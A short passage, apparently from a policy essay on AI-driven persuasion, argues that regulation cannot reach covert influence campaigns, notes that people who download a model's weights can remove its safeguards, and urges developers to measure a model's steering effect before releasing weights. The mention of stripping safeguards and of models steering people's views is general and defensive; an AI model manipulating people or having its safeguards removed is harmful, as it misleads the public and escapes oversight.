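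All of these rules also depend on a regulator being able to inspect and fine a company. Someone running a covert influence campaign won't label their messages, and if they have downloaded a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch how they use the model or set aside a comparison group. A developer that plans to release a model's weights therefore has to measure the steering effect beforehand, when it can still decide to keep the weights private.
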